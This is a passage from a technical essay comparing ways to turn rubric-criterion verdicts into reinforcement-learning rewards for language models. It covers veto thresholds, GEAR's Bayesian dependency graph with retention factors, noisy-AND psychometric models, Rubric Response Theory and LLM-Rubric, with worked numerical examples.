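where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted share of positive criteria that the response meets, and $V$ is 1 if the judge confirms any pitfall. A failed call to the judge doesn't count as a confirmed pitfall.

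Suppose one response has the right answer and 80% of the rubric points, but commits a pitfall. Another has the right answer, only 40% of the points and no pitfall. Under the veto, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.7. If the pitfall instead subtracted 2 points from a rubric with 15 positive points, the first would score 0.83 and outscore the second.

This change in order matters more than the size of the drop, because GRPO rescales the gaps within a group. A veto makes a difference when a response has other strengths that could outweigh an ordinary penalty.

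Defenders of hard rules can therefore accept the jump and reply that some conditions, such as safety, should be absolute. Clear writing doesn't make it acceptable to recommend a drug that could kill the patient. This is a good argument about utility, and anyone who accepts it should reject small penalties for dangerous advice.

A weighted sum can express the same priority with a large enough penalty. In a rubric with 12 positive points, a 13-point penalty for a violation puts every response that contains it below every response that doesn't, provided the judge's verdicts are correct and the code doesn't clip negative rewards.

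The argument is weaker as a defence of the threshold. Suppose a response is worth $S$ if it is safe and nothing if it isn't, and the judge gives a probability $v$ that it is unsafe. Its expected utility is $(1-v)S$, which falls smoothly as $v$ rises. Moving $v$ from 0.49 to 0.51 should reduce the reward by only 2% of $S$, even for someone who considers safety absolute. A veto at 0.5 removes the whole reward between those two values, yet it leaves full credit to a response with a 40% chance of being unsafe. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch that response but cause more false alarms, which add up across criteria. With three pitfalls and an independent 5% false alarm rate on each, 14% of harmless responses lose all their credit.

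The case for a veto also depends on what the rubric counts as a violation. In *V-Rubrics*, a language model writes the pitfalls, and its instructions describe them as common mistakes or hallucinations to avoid. Many of these are presumably ordinary errors, and it is hard to justify cancelling a correct answer because of them. The judge sees only the response and the text of the criterion, so it can't use the image to detect a mistaken pitfall. The average benchmark score was 67.74 after training with the rubric reward and 66.25 after training with a reward for the answer alone, but no experiment removed only the veto, so its contribution is unknown.

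Gates can also work against safety when they apply to penalties. Lv and colleagues give an example in which the parent criterion is "Mentions the patient is pregnant" and the child is a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The penalty applies only if the parent holds. If the judge checks the parent against the response, a response that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy is not penalized, although it most deserves the penalty. The gate should test whether the patient is pregnant, which depends on the conversation and is the same for every response in the group.

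## The case for a Bayesian network over criterion events

Lv and colleagues' method, GEAR, uses the same kind of dependency graph that a gate does, but has no threshold. It treats the rubric as a Bayesian network, a set of events joined by arrows in which each event's probability depends directly on its parents, the events that point to it. As a parent becomes more doubtful, the probability of its child falls gradually.

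(Shan and Shao also describe a Bayesian view of rubric rewards, but their uncertainty is about which criteria belong in the rubric. GEAR takes the rubric as given and is uncertain about which criteria the response meets.)

### False credit and false penalties

In false credit propagation, the flat sum rewards conclusions whose basis is missing. Lv and colleagues also use the term for penalties that count even when the condition that justifies them is absent. Suppose a rubric subtracts 3 points if a response doesn't warn that its medical advice is uncertain. The warning matters only if the response gives advice. A response that just asks the patient when the cramps occur needs no warning, but a literal judge may still score the violation 0.9 because the warning is missing. In a rubric with 12 positive points, the flat sum lowers the reward by 2.7/12 = 0.225 for this harmless omission.

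Lv and colleagues distinguish three problems: the rubric may omit a criterion, it may leave a dependence between criteria unstated, or the aggregation rule may ignore a dependence. GEAR addresses the last two by representing dependences as a graph and using the graph to calculate the reward, but it can't supply a missing criterion.

Another solution is to write the parent's condition into each child's text and keep the flat sum, much like the combined criteria that can make a weighted sum exact. Lv and colleagues also tried this, and it recovered part of GEAR's improvement in training. They attribute the rest to judging parent and child separately.

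### Building the graph

Qwen3-8B, a language model, labels the criteria and their dependencies before training begins. Its input includes the prompt and the criteria with their points, but none of the responses. Every response in a GRPO group is therefore scored with the same graph, and no response can influence the rules for its own score.

The model first assigns each criterion one of four roles. Core criteria cover the main requirements, such as correctness and safety. Additional criteria cover helpful refinements, and penalty criteria describe errors. Applicability criteria describe circumstances that determine whether another criterion is relevant, such as the user asking for personal medical advice.

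These roles limit which pairs of criteria the model can link. A core criterion can be the parent of another core criterion, an additional criterion or a penalty. An applicability criterion can be the parent of an additional criterion or a penalty. The code allows no other pairs, so an optional refinement can never become a prerequisite for a core requirement. The roles don't affect the reward in any other way.

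Qwen3-8B then classifies each candidate pair as having either no dependency or one of three types of edge. Lv and colleagues instruct it not to add an edge merely because two criteria cover similar content.

| Edge type | Effect of a failed parent | Example from the instructions | Retention factor $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | The child can still earn partial credit | Suggesting a muscle strain → adding that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
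| Strong prerequisite | The child should earn little or nothing | Explaining that the potassium reading is normal → concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | The child does not apply | Mentioning that the patient is pregnant → penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | 0 |

The retention factor is the share of the child's probability that remains when the parent fails. Lv and colleagues fixed its three values in advance and used them on every benchmark. The definitions determine the order of the values but not the exact numbers, and a factor of 0.1 or 0.3 would be just as plausible for a strong prerequisite.

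Finally, the code removes duplicate edges, edges from a criterion to itself and edges that break the role rules. It also deletes redundant or lower-priority edges until no cycles remain, because the calculation needs an order in which every parent comes before its children.

| Average per rubric | HealthBench (medical) | WritingBench (long-form writing) | PLawBench (legal cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
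| Criteria | 11.48 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Candidate edges | 21.36 | 5.74 | 3.82 |
| Edges kept | 10.92 | 2.86 | 1.94 |
| Share of rubrics with any edge | 91.8% | 78.6% | 71.2% |

Qwen3-8B keeps about half of the candidates on each benchmark. Of the criteria with parents, 70.0% have one, 24.4% have two and 5.6% have three or more, for an average of 1.37. If that average covers all three benchmarks, about two thirds of all criteria have a parent, so the graph affects most of the scores. More than a quarter of the legal rubrics have no edges, and for those GEAR gives the same reward as the flat sum.

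The role rules don't fully explain the number of candidates. On PLawBench, Lv and colleagues tell the model that the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutory basis are normally core criteria. Four core criteria form 12 ordered pairs, yet the average rubric has only 3.82 candidates. Either the model assigns fewer core roles than the instructions suggest, or another filter removes pairs.

Two annotators independently labelled 180 of the edges, 60 from each benchmark, and then resolved their disagreements. They judged 91.7% valid, and 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.80, so they mostly agreed about what counts as a dependency.

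These are good results for a small model, but one edge in five is wrong in some way. The two percentages correspond to 165 valid edges and 144 with the right type. At these rates, an average HealthBench rubric with about 11 edges would contain roughly one edge that shouldn't exist and another one or two of the wrong type.

The audit also can't show how many dependencies the model missed, because the annotators saw only the edges it kept. A missing edge leaves unearned credit in place, and an invented edge removes credit that the response earned. Lv and colleagues acknowledge both risks but measure only the risk of invented edges.

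### From edges to a reward

Let $\text{Pa}(i)$ be the parents of criterion $i$, and let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the retention factor on the edge from parent $j$. Given the states of its parents, the probability that criterion $i$ holds is

$$P(C_i = 1 \mid C_{\text{Pa}(i)}) = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \lambda_{ij}^{\,1 - C_j}$$

When a parent holds, the exponent is 0 and the factor is 1, so the judge's score doesn't change. (For activation edges, $0^0$ counts as 1.) When a parent fails, the score shrinks by the factor $\lambda_{ij}$. The formula therefore treats $p_i$ as the probability that the child holds if all its parents do.

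If all the edges in the potassium rubric are strong, the probability of C4 is 0.8 when both of its parents hold, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when one fails, and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 when both fail.

Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible pattern of criterion events:

$$P(C_1, \dots, C_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i \mid C_{\text{Pa}(i)})$$

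A criterion that fails contributes a factor of one minus its probability of holding. For example, the pattern behind false credit, in which C1 fails and the other three criteria hold, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.016 under the network. If the four events were independent, its probability would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.389.

The expected utility is the average number of points over all 16 patterns. GEAR keeps the assumption that points add up, so by linearity of expectation it needs only the marginal probability of each event. Lv and colleagues approximate these with the topological update, which starts with the criteria that have no parents and works down through the graph:

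$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\lambda_{ij} + (1 - \lambda_{ij})\,\hat{q}_j\big)$$

Each bracket averages over two cases: the parent holds, with probability $\hat{q}_j$, and the child's score stays the same, or the parent fails, with probability $1 - \hat{q}_j$, and the score is multiplied by $\lambda_{ij}$. Multiplying these averages together is exact if the parents are independent and approximate if they share an ancestor, as C2 and C3 do.

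The reward is the flat sum with the adjusted probabilities in place of the scores:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat{q}_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

GEAR reduces to the earlier rules in two limiting cases. If every retention factor is 1, parents have no effect and the reward is the flat sum. If every factor is 0 and the judge gives only verdicts, a child counts only when its verdict and all its ancestors' verdicts are "yes", which is the gate. With graded scores and factors of 0, the update multiplies probabilities instead of applying a threshold.

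The judge gave C2 a score of 0.9 because the response almost certainly concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause. Doubt about C1 is no reason to think that this conclusion is missing from the text, so the adjusted probability for C2 makes more sense as the probability that the conclusion is present and has earned its points.

A non-additive utility can produce the same number. Suppose C2 is worth 3 points when C1 is also met and 0.6 points when it isn't, and the two scores are probabilities of independent events. The expected credit for C2 is then 3 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.404 points, which is what GEAR gives it with a strong edge. The instructions to Qwen3-8B fit this reading, since they define a strong prerequisite by how much credit the child should receive without its parent. A retention factor is therefore at least partly a choice about what the rubric should reward,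 and data on how often criteria occur together can't settle that choice.

### The potassium rubric with strong edges

C1 has no parents and keeps its score of 0.4. C2 and C3 each become

$$0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4) = 0.468$$

and C4 becomes

$$0.8 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.468)^2 = 0.264$$

The total is 1.6 + 1.404 + 0.936 + 0.792 = 4.73 points, which gives a reward of 0.394, compared with 0.708 for the flat sum. The result depends heavily on the type of edge, as the same calculation with other retention factors shows.

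| Retention factor on every edge | C2 and C3 | C4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat sum) | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| 0.6 (weak) | 0.684 | 0.611 | 0.571 |
| 0.2 (strong) | 0.468 | 0.264 | 0.394 |
| 0 (activation) | 0.360 | 0.104 | 0.309 |

If the model labels all the edges weak when they should be strong, the reward rises by 0.177. That would be enough to reorder responses if only some of them have a doubtful C1, so the audit's figure for edge types matters as much as its figure for valid edges.

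The two potassium responses tied under the flat sum. With strong edges, the second gets a reward of 0.590. Like the gate, GEAR gives a higher reward to the response that states the basic fact clearly, but it does not take away nearly all of the other's reward.

GEAR also avoids the gate's jump in reward. When C1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the reward rises only from 0.464 to 0.479. This smoothness is probably its greatest advantage over a gate when judges are noisy.

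Still, GEAR is more sensitive than the flat sum to mistakes about a parent. A small error in C1's score changes the total as if C1 were worth about 9 points instead of 4, because it also changes the credit for C2, C3 and C4. If every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the reward has a standard deviation of roughly 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the flat sum and 0.3 for the gate. GEAR users therefore have a good reason to make extra judge calls on criteria with many descendants.

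### How suppression spreads

A perfect judge's scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1 give a reward of 0.667 under the flat sum and 0.116 under GEAR with strong edges, so GEAR removes most of the false credit. However, the update has a less obvious property when criteria form a chain, with a single strong edge from each one to the next.

Suppose the first criterion in such a chain scores 0 and all the others score 1. The second then keeps 0.2 of its credit, the third 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, the fourth 0.49 and the fifth 0.59. The effect of the failure fades with distance because the second criterion still has a 20% chance of holding, and if it holds it fully supports the third. A conclusion four steps from the missing fact therefore keeps almost three times as much credit as one drawn directly from it.

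An author who wants a missing fact to undermine everything built on it would need to add direct edges from that fact to its more distant descendants. In the chain, adding a strong edge from the first criterion to the third would reduce the third criterion's credit from 0.36 to 0.07. But Lv and colleagues tell Qwen3-8B to keep the graph sparse for writing and legal tasks, and for legal tasks also to avoid redundant dependencies. These instructions discourage it from adding such edges.

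The number of parents also affects a criterion's score. C4 has two parents, and each multiplies its score by 0.574. Lv and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the maximum of these factors, any of which would leave C4 at 0.460 instead of 0.264. The product gave the best results in training. Multiplying makes sense if every parent is necessary, but it lowers a criterion's credit simply because the graph lists more parents for it. With five strong parents that each have a probability of 0.9, a child keeps 66% of its score.

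For penalties, suppression raises the reward, as Lv and colleagues intend. In the earlier example, the missing warning has an activation edge from "gives medical advice". If the judge scores that parent 0.05, the probability of the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.045, and the deduction falls from 2.7 points to 0.135.

GEAR shares the gate's problem with the pregnancy example. Suppose mentioning the pregnancy earns 2 points and recommending the unsafe drug costs 8. A response that does both gets −6 points, while one that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy gets 0. More generally, when a response commits a violation with certainty, failing the parent pays whenever

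$$(1 - \lambda_{ij})\,|w_i| > w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the parent's credit and $w_i$ the child's penalty. (This assumes that the parent has no other children.) A strong prerequisite can create the same incentive, since core criteria are allowed to be parents of penalties. Checking this inequality before training would be cheap.

### The formula's origins in educational testing

The conditional probability in GEAR is much older than rubric rewards. It belongs to the noisy-AND family, which describes an effect that normally needs several conditions. *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) gives each condition two numbers. The first, $c_j$, is the probability that the condition does its part when it holds. The second, $s_j$, is the probability that a substitute replaces it when it doesn't hold. The probability of the effect is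 the product of these numbers, which we can rearrange:

$$\prod_{j:\,C_j = 1} c_j \prod_{j:\,C_j = 0} s_j = \Big(\prod_j c_j\Big) \prod_{j:\,C_j = 0} \frac{s_j}{c_j}$$

The bracket on the right is the baseline, the probability when every condition holds, and it corresponds to $p_i$ in GEAR. Each ratio $s_j/c_j$ is a retention factor. For example, if a child with one parent occurs 90% of the time when its parent does and 18% when it doesn't, the baseline is 0.9 and the retention factor is 0.2.

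Educational testing uses the same rearrangement to model how students with different skills answer exam questions. Chung and Johnson (2017), in *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Reduced RUM*, trace it to a model from 1995 whose parameters data could not pin down. In 2002, Hartz rewrote that model with a baseline for each question and a penalty for each missing skill. A simpler version, the reduced reparameterized unified model, gives the probability that student $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

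$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \pi_j^* \prod_{k} \big(r_{jk}^*\big)^{(1 - \alpha_{ik})\,q_{jk}}$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is 1 if the question requires skill $k$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is 1 if the student has that skill. The baseline $\pi_j^*$ is the probability that a student with every required skill answers correctly. Each required skill the student lacks multiplies this probability by $r_{jk}^*$, a number between 0 and 1. Replacing the skills with parent criteria and the answer with the child criterion gives GEAR's formula. Pérez and Vomlel (2024), in *Enhancing Bayesian Networks with Psychometric Models*, show that the noisy-AND model and the reduced unified model are the same.

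The two applications get their baselines and penalties differently. In an exam, researchers observe the answers but not the skills, so they can estimate the baselines and penalties from many students' answers and check how well the model fits. *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) uses one baseline per question and one penalty per required skill, and a question's baseline is the same for every student. In GEAR, the judge supplies a new baseline for every response, the penalties are fixed in advance, and nobody observes the criterion events during training.

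Pérez and Vomlel provide some evidence that the product form is reasonable when researchers can estimate its parameters. They described a 30-question mathematics exam in terms of six skills and fitted several models to the answers of 12,709 Czech students. One measure of fit summarizes the gaps between the observed and predicted correlations for pairs of questions, and a value below 0.05 counts as good.

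| Model | Effect of missing skills | Fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple noisy-AND | One guessing probability, however many skills are missing | 0.078 |
| Noisy-AND | A separate penalty for each missing skill | 0.050 |
| General | Separate penalties plus interactions between skills | 0.042 |

The simple model resembles a gate that allows for guesses and slips, and it fits clearly worse than the model with separate penalties. Adding interactions improves the fit further, but by less. This supports the form of GEAR's equation over a gate, at least for mathematics exams. It isn't evidence for or against 0.2 as the penalty for a medical conclusion without its premise. Lv and colleagues suggest learning a separate factor for each edge in future work, which would require labels showing how much credit people give a child criterion when its parent fails.

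The usual reason to choose a noisy-AND model is that it needs far fewer numbers than a full table of conditional probabilities. Díez and Druzdzel (2006) explain in *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering* that a full table grows exponentially with the number of parents, which makes it hard for experts to fill in or for researchers to learn from data. Noisy-AND and similar models avoid this growth because each parent contributes independently, a property that *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* calls causal independence.

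This reason is weaker for rubrics because 94.4% of dependent criteria have one or two parents, so a full table would rarely need more than four numbers. The product form needs three numbers for a criterion with two parents and, like the table, two for a criterion with one. An author who thinks that one failed parent should void C4, so that a second failure makes no difference, could write that into the table. The harder problem would be getting a small language model to choose such numbers consistently for thousands of rubrics.

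### Relations that the network leaves out

Lv and colleagues restrict GEAR to dependencies in which a doubtful parent can only suppress its child. GEAR doesn't cover alternatives, compensation, mutual exclusion, cycles or parents that raise a child's probability.

Alternatives may be the most common of these in medical advice. A response might justify looking for another cause of the cramps by explaining that the potassium reading is normal or by pointing out that the patient takes a drug that can cause cramps. Either reason is enough. But if GEAR treats both as strong prerequisites, a response that gives only one keeps 20% of the credit for the advice.

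Other models handle this case. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (Fang, Liu and Ying, 2017) describes one in which any one of several attributes is enough for a positive answer. Psychiatric assessments use it because any of several disorders may explain the same symptom. In another model from the paper, each attribute adds to a score that a logistic curve converts into a probability, so one attribute can make up for the lack of another. *Modelling Assessment Rubrics through Bayesian Networks* (2022) builds a model of pupils' skills from an assessment rubric using noisy-OR gates, in which any one parent can produce the child. GEAR could probably add an "any of these" edge type without changing the rest of the method, although Qwen3-8B would then have to label groups of parents instead of pairs.

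Mutual exclusion is a problem only if the scores are inconsistent. A response can't recommend both calling an ambulance now and waiting until tomorrow, so the probabilities of those two events shouldn't add up to more than 1. If a judge scores them 0.8 and 0.7, GEAR has no edge that would correct the conflict. An additive utility doesn't need such an edge when the scores are correct, because linearity of expectation holds for exclusive events too.

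Cycles arise when two criteria support each other, as a diagnosis and the explanation of the symptoms might. The graph builder has to delete one of the two edges, and the choice affects the reward. Suppose the two criteria score 0.4 and 0.9. With a strong edge from the first to the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.468. With the edge reversed, they are 0.368 and 0.9. At equal weights, the same response gets 46% more credit with the reversed edge.

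A parent can't raise its child above the judge's score, and a child has no effect on its parent. GEAR uses the judge's scores to set the conditional probabilities and never treats them as observations, so C1 stays at 0.4 even if the judge is certain about C2, C3 and C4. In a typical diagnostic network, by contrast, symptoms are observations that change the probability of a disease.

That may waste useful evidence. If a response draws every correct conclusion from a normal reading, it may well have stated that the reading is normal, and the judge may have misread one sentence. Chung and Johnson explain that the full unified model included a term for a student's general ability beyond the listed skills, which is common to all of the student's answers. The reduced version sets this term to 1.

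## The case for treating verdicts as evidence of one hidden quality

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), from Yazdani and colleagues, builds the reward from the kind of general ability that GEAR's formula leaves out. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. Similarly, a teacher uses marks to judge how good a student is at algebra, and a wrong answer to an easy question is stronger evidence of weakness than a wrong answer to a hard one.

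### Difficulty, discrimination and quality

The model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests. Response $i$ has a hidden quality $z_i$, and criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which must be positive. The probability that the response passes the criterion is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response passes by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a pitfall. If its quality equals the difficulty, it passes half the time. The discrimination sets how steeply the probability changes around that point. One unit above the difficulty, the pass probability is 0.69 for a discrimination of 0.5, 0.84 for 1 and 0.98 for 2.

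RRT assumes local independence, so the probability of a response's verdicts is a product. With $G_{ij} = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, it is

$$p(G_i \mid z_i) = \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,G_{ij}}\,(1 - P_{ij})^{1 - G_{ij}}$$

This product alone can't grade a response that passes every criterion, because a higher quality would always make the passes more likely. RRT therefore adds a prior, which describes quality before any verdicts are known, and uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the prior by the product gives the posterior distribution, up to a constant, and the reward $\hat{z}_i$ is its mode, the most probable quality. Yazdani and colleagues prove that the posterior has only one peak and that an extra pass always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same.

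### Three responses with equal points

Suppose a rubric has three criteria that are worth equal points and each have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Three responses each pass two of the criteria.

| Criterion that the response fails | Flat sum | RRT with the normal curve | RRT with a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest ($b = 1$) | 0.667 | 0.341 | 0.305 |
| Middle ($b = 0$) | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.305 |
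| Easiest ($b = -1$) | 0.667 | 0.249 | 0.305 |

To find the mode, we set the slope of the log posterior to zero. With $\phi$ for the normal density, the response that fails the hardest criterion has

$$\frac{\phi(z+1)}{\Phi(z+1)} + \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)} - \frac{\phi(1-z)}{\Phi(1-z)} - z = 0$$

The two passes raise the estimate, while the failure and the prior lower it. At $z = 0.341$ the four terms are 0.178, 0.594, −0.431 and −0.341, which sum to zero.

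As expected, the response that fails the easiest criterion ranks last. Less obviously, failing the middle criterion is better than failing the hardest. Under the normal curve, a verdict has more influence the further the criterion's difficulty is from the response's quality. At a quality of 0.35, the influence is 1.99 for the easiest criterion, 1.69 for the hardest and 1.62 for the middle one, so failing the middle one lowers the estimated quality least.

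If these three responses were the whole GRPO group, the flat sum would give each an advantage of zero. RRT would give them about 0.4, 0.9 and −1.4, in table order. These differences matter less in a varied group, since passing all three criteria gives 1.07 and passing none gives −1.07.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

The logistic curve is the usual alternative to the normal one. For any smooth curve $F$, the reward solves

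$$\sum_j a_j\, s(u_{ij})\,(G_{ij} - P_{ij}) - z_i = 0, \qquad s(u) = \frac{F'(u)}{F(u)\,(1 - F(u))}$$

where $u_{ij} = a_j(z_i - b_j)$. For the logistic curve, $s(u)$ is always 1, and we can move the verdicts to one side:

$$\sum_j a_j\, G_{ij} = \sum_j a_j P_{ij} + z_i$$

The right side increases with quality and is the same function for every response to the prompt, so the left side, a count of passes weighted by discrimination, determines how responses rank. Difficulty can change the gaps between rewards but not their order. A logistic version of RRT would therefore rank responses exactly as a weighted sum does.

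For the normal curve, $s(u)$ is 1.60 at zero and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from zero. Yazdani and colleagues prove that changing one criterion's difficulty can then reverse the order of two responses. In their example, all discriminations are 1, one response passes two criteria of difficulty 0, and the other passes only a third, harder criterion. The second response ranks above the first once the third criterion's difficulty reaches about 3.9.

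That is an extreme value, and a response would need an unlikely success to benefit from it. When the researchers set every discrimination to 1 and applied both curves to real verdicts on medical and science prompts, neither curve ranked a response with fewer passes above one with more. The normal curve broke ties in 83.3% of the pairs with equal pass counts on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts, while the logistic curve broke none.

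The case against a weighted sum therefore depends on the choice of curve, and the data give little basis for choosing. After rescaling, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than 0.01. The model gives a random pass a higher probability than a random failure 87.1% of the time on average with the normal curve and 86.3% with the logistic. Both figures were measured on the same verdicts used to fit the model.

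The curves differ mainly in their tails, where a judge's errors can matter most. In the example with a difficulty of 3.9, a response of quality 0.76 would pass the hard criterion less than 0.1% of the time. When Yazdani and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5.5, repeat its verdicts, 1.3% of them differed from the majority of three. A reported pass that unlikely is therefore probably a mistake, but the normal curve treats it as very strong evidence of quality. They tried adding a floor to the curve to allow for lucky passes, but this did not improve the average fit.

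### No fixed weights are best at every quality level

A good measure of quality should rise quickly as quality improves and vary little among responses of the same quality. For any number $T$ computed from the verdicts, the local signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

$$\text{SNR}_T(z) = \frac{\big(\partial_z\, \mathbb{E}[T \mid z]\big)^2}{\text{Var}(T \mid z)}$$

Theorem 2 in Yazdani and colleagues' paper gives an upper limit for this ratio under the normal curve and local independence:

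$$\text{SNR}_T(z) \le I(z) = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2\, \phi(u_j)^2}{P_j\,(1 - P_j)}$$

The limit $I(z)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the verdicts can reveal about quality near $z$. The proof shows that the slope of $T$'s average equals its covariance with the slope of the log likelihood, and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A weighted sum reaches the limit only if

$$w_j \propto \frac{a_j\, \phi(u_j)}{P_j\,(1 - P_j)}$$

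for every criterion. The right side depends on quality through $u_j$ and $P_j$. If any two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed weights satisfy the condition at every quality level. For the three criteria in the worked case, the best weights are as follows.

| Criterion | Quality −1 | Quality 0 | Quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.43 |
| Middle | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.81 |
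| Hardest | 2.43 | 1.81 | 1.60 |

Among weak responses, the best measure emphasizes the hardest criterion, and among strong ones it emphasizes the easiest.

The loss from using a fixed sum, which the theorem doesn't quantify, is very small here. Equal weights reach 99.6% of the limit at quality 0 and 98.7% at quality 1. Differences in discrimination matter more. If the difficulties are all 0 and the discriminations are 0.5, 1 and 2, equal weights reach only 78% of the limit at quality 0 and 68% at quality 1. Fixed weights proportional to discrimination reach 100% and 98%. In these examples, someone who knew the discriminations could use a weighted sum with almost no loss.

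(The posterior mode isn't exactly the measure that reaches the limit. It also includes the prior, and the verdicts themselves affect how far the estimate moves.)

### Learning the parameters from a criterion's text

Researchers can estimate how hard each question on a school exam is from thousands of students' answers, but a rubric for one prompt may have only eight responses in a training step. Yazdani and colleagues compared two separate sets of eight responses on criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses pass, and found that the majority verdict differed 26 to 32% of the time.

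RRT therefore predicts the parameters from text. A frozen embedding model turns the prompt and the criterion into lists of numbers, and two small neural networks, together called the Response Parameter Network, convert these into a discrimination and a difficulty. Once trained on stored verdicts, the network can estimate parameters for criteria that were not in its training data.

The network continues to learn during training through online expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps:

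1. With the network fixed, RRT finds the most probable quality of each response. These qualities are the GRPO rewards.
2. With the qualities fixed, RRT adjusts the network slightly so that the observed verdicts become more probable.

For $N$ responses and $K$ criteria, the second step reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j} \log p(G_{ij} \mid \hat{z}_i) + \frac{0.05}{K}\sum_j (\log a_j)^2$$

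The last term keeps discriminations near 1. Together with the prior, it also fixes the scale, since doubling every quality and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the pass probabilities unchanged.

Text predicts difficulty moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 between predicted difficulty and the actual failure rate across four datasets. Updating the network during training slightly raises the correlation between its predicted pass rates and the pass rates at the next step, from 0.579 to 0.596.

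Continual updating can also change the reward for a given pattern of verdicts. As the trained model learns to meet a criterion, the criterion's estimated difficulty should fall, and failing it then lowers the reward more. This larger penalty makes sense for measuring a response against its peers, but it arises without anyone deciding that the criterion has become more important.

### Does one quality explain the verdicts?

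If a shared quality exists, most of a response's verdicts should help predict the one left out. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by hiding each verdict in turn and predicting it. They scored the predictions with the same measure of fit, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Prediction from | All verdicts together | Responses compared on one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion text only | 74.1% | 50.0% |
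| Share of other criteria passed | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| RRT with every discrimination set to 1 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| RRT | 79.5% | 65.8% |

The left column tests whether a method can tell both hard criteria from easy ones and good responses from bad ones. RRT does best there because it combines both kinds of information. However, GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the right column is more relevant to a reward. In that column, the other verdicts help, which supports the idea of a shared quality, but counting the passes works as well as RRT.

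A second test splits each rubric randomly in half, ranks the responses with each half and measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Using RRT instead of points raises tau from 0.124 to 0.275 on one science dataset, and by 0.005 to 0.036 on the other three. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, because a group scores zero if either half ties all the responses. Even with RRT, tau is only 0.25 to 0.28, so the ranking from one half only weakly predicts the ranking from the other.

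The evidence for RRT is better when the judge is unreliable on particular criteria. The researchers flipped verdicts and measured how closely the resulting GRPO advantages matched those from a simple count of the original verdicts. For this test, they estimated each rubric's parameters from 48 responses instead of using the network. When the errors affected a fixed 30% of the criteria on medical prompts, the similarity was 55.7% for RRT, 47.7% for points, 44.1% for POW3R and 38.8% for DIVA. Random errors make a criterion agree less with the others, so RRT can lower that criterion's discrimination, whereas rules based on variance are more likely to raise its weight.

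This protection is limited to errors that differ by criterion, because an error that helps one response on every criterion looks the same as higher quality. When the errors fell evenly on all criteria, or the judge became more lenient towards longer responses, counting passes beat RRT by about a point.

### Letting people or the judge define quality

RRT infers quality from agreement among the criteria, with no outside check on what they agree about. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings to learn how to combine the criteria.

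Their rubric has eight questions about a conversation with an IT help assistant, such as whether it is concise and cites good sources, and a ninth about overall user satisfaction. For each question separately, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, usually a score from 1 to 4. A small neural network uses all these probabilities to predict how a particular person would answer. Some of its parameters are shared by everyone and others are specific to each person, because people differ in what they value and how generously they score. The researchers trained it on 741 sets of ratings of artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. Always guessing the average satisfaction gives a typical error of 0.82.

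| Prediction of a person's satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's own overall rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same rating, adjusted to each person | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, without personal parameters | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, with personal parameters | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The same, with the person's own answers to the eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

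The detailed questions help. In the last row, accurate answers to the same eight questions double the correlation, which suggests that the language model's answers are a bigger weakness than the method of combining them.

The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile, though. On the artificial conversations, guessing the average also gives an error of 0.82, while Hashemi and colleagues report an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401. If the reported error and correlation both covered all the ratings together, that correlation would imply an error of at least 0.75. They may have calculated the correlation separately for each person. In that case, much of the reduction in error could come from learning how generously each person rates, which wouldn't help rank responses.

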